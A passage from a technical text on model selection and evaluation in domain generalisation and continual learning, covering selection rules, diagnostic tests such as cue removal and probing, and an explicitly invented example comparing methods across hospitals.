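| Oracle selection | 30.0 | 65.2 |

Invariant risk minimisation could produce a network that mostly ignored colour, but neither of the first two rules selected it. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both source domains, so validation favours networks that rely on colour. Withholding one source domain doesn't help, because colour indicates the same labels in both.

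Withholding domains can even lead to a worse choice of settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead used the domain with 90% agreement as the unseen one, the source domains had 80% and 10% agreement. Ordinary training scored 72.7% on the unseen domain with pooled validation but only 46.0% when they withheld each source domain in turn. With one of two source domains withheld, each network trains on a single domain, which provides no evidence that colour is unreliable. A network that follows colour scores 10% or 20% on the withheld domain, while one that has learned nothing scores 50%. Choosing settings by these scores therefore probably favoured ones with which the network learned almost nothing.

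Coloured digits are an extreme case. On the other six DomainBed datasets, ordinary training averaged 69.5% accuracy when models were selected by pooled validation, 68.7% with withheld domains and 70.7% with oracle selection.

Oracle selection is not a fair test because it chooses settings using data that the test should keep unseen. Suppose 20 settings are equally good at new hospitals in general, but their scores at the fifth hospital vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points above their average there, and this advantage will not carry over to a sixth hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to compare methods, and recommend that researchers label such results clearly and limit how often they consult the unseen domain.

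Papers still differ in how they select models. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) chooses settings and checkpoints by source validation accuracy alone, then reports results on the unseen domain for the chosen settings over three seeds. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensor data, also relies mainly on source validation, but adds oracle results with a warning about leakage. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses oracle selection for its comparisons.

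Selecting models on validation data from the source domains avoids leakage from the test domain, but can still favour models that rely on spurious cues. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that checkpoints with high source validation accuracy often did badly on the test domain, and attributed this to spurious correlations in the validation data. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026), selecting settings on a withheld source domain missed some that had better test accuracy. This had little effect on the standard training method but affected all the methods designed to correct for differences between domains. A selection rule can therefore put some methods at a disadvantage in a comparison.

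#### A test of a more careful rule

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) reports the most careful recent test. Zaveri designed a selection rule on two image datasets and tested it on two others. For each unseen domain, the rule starts with 64 settings and keeps the 16 with the best pooled validation accuracy. It then withholds each source domain in turn and chooses the setting with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation across the withheld domains. Subtracting the standard deviation favours settings whose accuracy varies little between domains.

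Zaveri fixed the rule before training on the two new datasets, which contain wildlife photographs from four camera locations and images of the interiors of ten car models. On average, the rule scored 0.1 points higher than pooled validation, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. It did better in 5 of the 14 unseen domains and worse in 9, and in 11 of the 14 the sign of the difference changed from one training seed to another. In all 14, the setting chosen by the rule scored better on consistency across the source domains than the one chosen by pooled validation, so the rule worked as intended on the source data.

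These results show that a rule can closely imitate deployment without choosing better settings. This may be because each trial network trains on one fewer domain than the final network, which matters most when there are few source domains. Withholding domains could still help, since the interval includes gains of up to 1 point.

Zaveri's design also shows how easily an unseen domain can stop being a valid test of generalisation. If a developer holds out each of five hospitals in turn and then revises the method because of the results, all five have influenced it, so a fair test of the revised method needs a sixth hospital.

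#### Selection during a sequence

Continual learning makes model selection harder because the earlier data may be gone. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) found that many studies tuned their settings on test data. It proposes tuning on a sequence built from one dataset and testing on a similar sequence built from another. For the tumour network, a developer could choose the settings using images of a different tissue.

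Trying each setting on the full sequence is also unrealistic if the data arrive only once. *Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) therefore chooses settings on roughly the first 20% of tasks, or on the first two when there are only five. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses only the current task. To find roughly the strongest penalty that still allows learning, it starts with one so strong that the network cannot learn the task, then weakens it until validation accuracy reaches a set share of what the network could achieve with no penalty. This needs no old images, but a strong penalty may preserve a cue the network learned at the first hospital.

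Janetzky and colleagues chose their settings using validation data from all the source domains, which a developer without access to the earlier hospitals' data could not do directly. Each hospital could instead test the candidate networks on its own validation images and send back only the scores. Averaging these scores with equal weight for each hospital is a reasonable default. After the final choice, the developer can test the rejected settings on the unseen hospital. If some of them do much better than the chosen one, as happened with the coloured digits, the way the settings were chosen is part of the problem. If they all do badly, the cause is more likely to be the method or the data.

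### Diagnostic tests

Accuracy alone does not explain why a network fails. Four kinds of test can narrow down the cause.

Removing or reversing a suspected cue tests whether the network relies on it. In the earlier example with shape and colour, a network that follows colour scores 95% on its own domain, about 50% if the images are grey and 5% if the colours are swapped. A network that follows shape scores 85% in all three cases. Swapping gives a larger effect, but removal is often easier with real images. Any edit also makes the images less familiar, which can itself lower the score, so the developer should compare the drop with the drop from a similar edit that leaves the cue in place. For example, a black square over an empty corner is a control for a black square over a hospital's mark.

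Worst-domain accuracy distinguishes a small loss in every domain from a serious failure in one. If four hospitals all score 90%, their average is the same as if they scored 97%, 97%, 97% and 69%. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence that choosing a model by average accuracy can give much worse results than choosing it by accuracy on the worst group of examples. Choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which are often missing, but worst-domain accuracy requires only the hospital's name. The lowest score is sensitive to noise, so a hospital with only 50 test images should not decide the result alone.

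Probing, which trains a new linear classifier on a network's frozen features, tests whether the network still has information that its outputs no longer use. If the classifier does well on images from a hospital seen earlier in training, and the network itself does badly on them, the useful features are still there. The same probe on a network trained without that hospital's images is a good comparison.

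Few-shot relearning tests how quickly a network can recover. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences of up to 20 image tasks. They saved each network after every task and tested it on all past and future tasks, first without further training and then after training on one, two, five or ten examples.

Plain fine-tuning often left accuracy on earlier tasks close to guessing. After training on five examples, the network came close to the accuracy of methods that had used replay throughout. This improvement was much larger on earlier tasks than on tasks the network had not yet trained on, so the five examples alone do not explain it, and the network must have kept something from its earlier training.

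All the methods had similar accuracy on a task just after training on it, which is the usual measure, but the same test showed that they differed widely in how well they learned future tasks from ten examples. EWC became worse at learning future tasks as the longer sequences went on, but its accuracy on the current task did not reflect this decline. The decline occurred even when the classes stayed the same and each task rotated the digits by a further 20 degrees.

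Quick relearning doesn't show that the recovered knowledge is useful elsewhere. Retraining a network on images from the first hospital could restore its reliance on the tint of those images as easily as its knowledge of tissue. The relearning test is most relevant when the developer can obtain a few labelled images before using the network.

The table shows how these tests distinguish four failures involving an old hospital. "Probe" is the accuracy of a new linear classifier on the final network's features.

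| Failure | Accuracy after learning the hospital | Final accuracy | Probe | Final accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network never learned the hospital well | Low | Low | Varies | Low |
| Later training destroyed the features | High | Low | Low | Low |
| The features remain, but the outputs no longer use them well | High | Low | High | Low |
| The network relies on a cue | High | High | High | Low |

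Only the last failure leaves final accuracy high, so a developer who looks for problems only where accuracy has fallen will miss it.

### A sample report

Suppose a developer uses the protocol to compare two new methods, D and E, on images from five hospitals, holding out each hospital in turn. Half of the images at each hospital show tumours. All the numbers are invented, and the source-hospital results are averages over the five choices of unseen hospital.

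| Measure | Fine-tuning | Plain replay | Method D | Method E | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy just after learning each source hospital (%) | 94 | 93 | 95 | 93 | – |
| Backward transfer (points) | −8 | −2 | −0.8 | −4 | – |
| Final accuracy, source hospitals (%) | 88 | 91.5 | 94.4 | 90 | 95 |
| Final accuracy, worst source hospital (%) | 82 | 89 | 93 | 86 | 93 |
| Final accuracy, unseen hospital, mean of five (%) | 80 | 84 | 82 | 87 | 88 |
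| Final accuracy, unseen hospital, worst of five (%) | 70 | 78 | 52 | 85 | 82 |
| Drop from peak at the unseen hospital (points) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Final accuracy, source hospitals, greyscale images (%) | 75 | 80 | 66 | 88 | 86 |

Method D is clearly better at the source hospitals, where it forgets less than 1 point and comes within 1 point of joint training. But it does worse on average than plain replay at the unseen hospitals, and the individual results show why.

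| Unseen hospital | Method D (%) | Method E (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 89 |
| 2 | 90 | 88 |
| 3 | 89 | 87 |
| 4 | 88 | 86 |
| 5 | 52 | 85 |

Method D beats method E by 2 points at four hospitals but performs near chance at the fifth. A developer who held out only one of the five, chosen at random, would have an 80% chance of preferring method D.

Forgetting does not explain the failure at hospital 5. Accuracy at the unseen hospital fell by an average of only 1 point from its peak, so even if the whole loss occurred at hospital 5, the network never scored above 57% there. The greyscale test suggests that the network relies on the colour of the stain, since removing colour lowers method D's score by 28 points and method E's by only 2. Method E's result also shows that greyscale images contain enough information to find tumours. The next step would be to compare the stain at hospital 5 with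 those at the other hospitals, and to test method D on hospital 5's images after adjusting their colours to match.

Method E's higher average depends entirely on hospital 5, and a sixth hospital might resemble the first four. There is still good reason to prefer method E for unfamiliar hospitals, because a network that sometimes does little better than guessing is dangerous if nobody can tell in advance where that will happen.

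### One score or two

A single score would make it easier to rank methods. The obvious candidate is a weighted average of source accuracy S and unseen accuracy U:

score = wS + (1 − w)U

The weighted average is 94.4w + 82(1 − w) for method D and 90w + 87(1 − w) for method E. Which method ranks higher depends on w, which the experiment cannot determine. The two averages are equal when w is about 0.53. With equal weights, method E is slightly ahead, by 88.5 to 88.2, but when w is 0.6, method D is ahead, by 89.4 to 88.8.

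A combined score can also hide where methods fail. Yan and colleagues report accuracy both over all domains and separately for the tasks' own domains and the other domains. The separate figures show that most methods lost accuracy mainly on the other domains.

*The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning* (Schaul, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2018) left open whether to combine competing objectives with fixed weights or keep them separate. For evaluation, keeping them separate is usually better. A combined score makes sense if the developer knows how the network will be used. If 70% of its future patients will come from the source hospitals and 30% from new ones, w = 0.7 gives the expected accuracy over all patients, assuming the unseen hospitals are typical of the new ones. Even then, the average would hide method D's failure at hospital 5.

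A combined score should not include backward transfer. Final accuracy already reflects any loss from forgetting, so adding backward transfer would count that loss twice and favour methods that learn each domain badly at first.

A minimum requirement is often more useful than a weight. The developer might require at least 85% at every source hospital and then choose the method with the best result at its worst unseen hospital. Plain replay and methods D and E all meet the requirement, and method E has the highest worst-case result at unseen hospitals.

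Retention alone is the right target when the network will be used only on domains in the training sequence. If four hospitals train a network for their own use, test images from those hospitals represent its future work, and method D is the better choice. The network can then legitimately use a tint that accompanies tumours at all four hospitals, as long as the association holds. A new scanner or staining protocol would create a new domain, so the hospitals would need to keep testing. They should also judge the network by its final accuracy at each hospital instead of by backward transfer, which measures how much accuracy has changed, because patients are affected by how often the network is wrong.

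The opposite case is a network that will only be used at new hospitals. Accuracy at the source hospitals then matters only as evidence of accuracy elsewhere, and the evaluation should not penalise a method for forgetting a misleading cue. If each new hospital can label a few images first, the choice of method should depend on accuracy after few-shot training. Suppose training on 20 labelled images from hospital 5 raised method D's accuracy there from 52% to 90% and method E's from 85% to 88%. Method D would be the better choice at that hospital too, provided that nobody used the network before that training.
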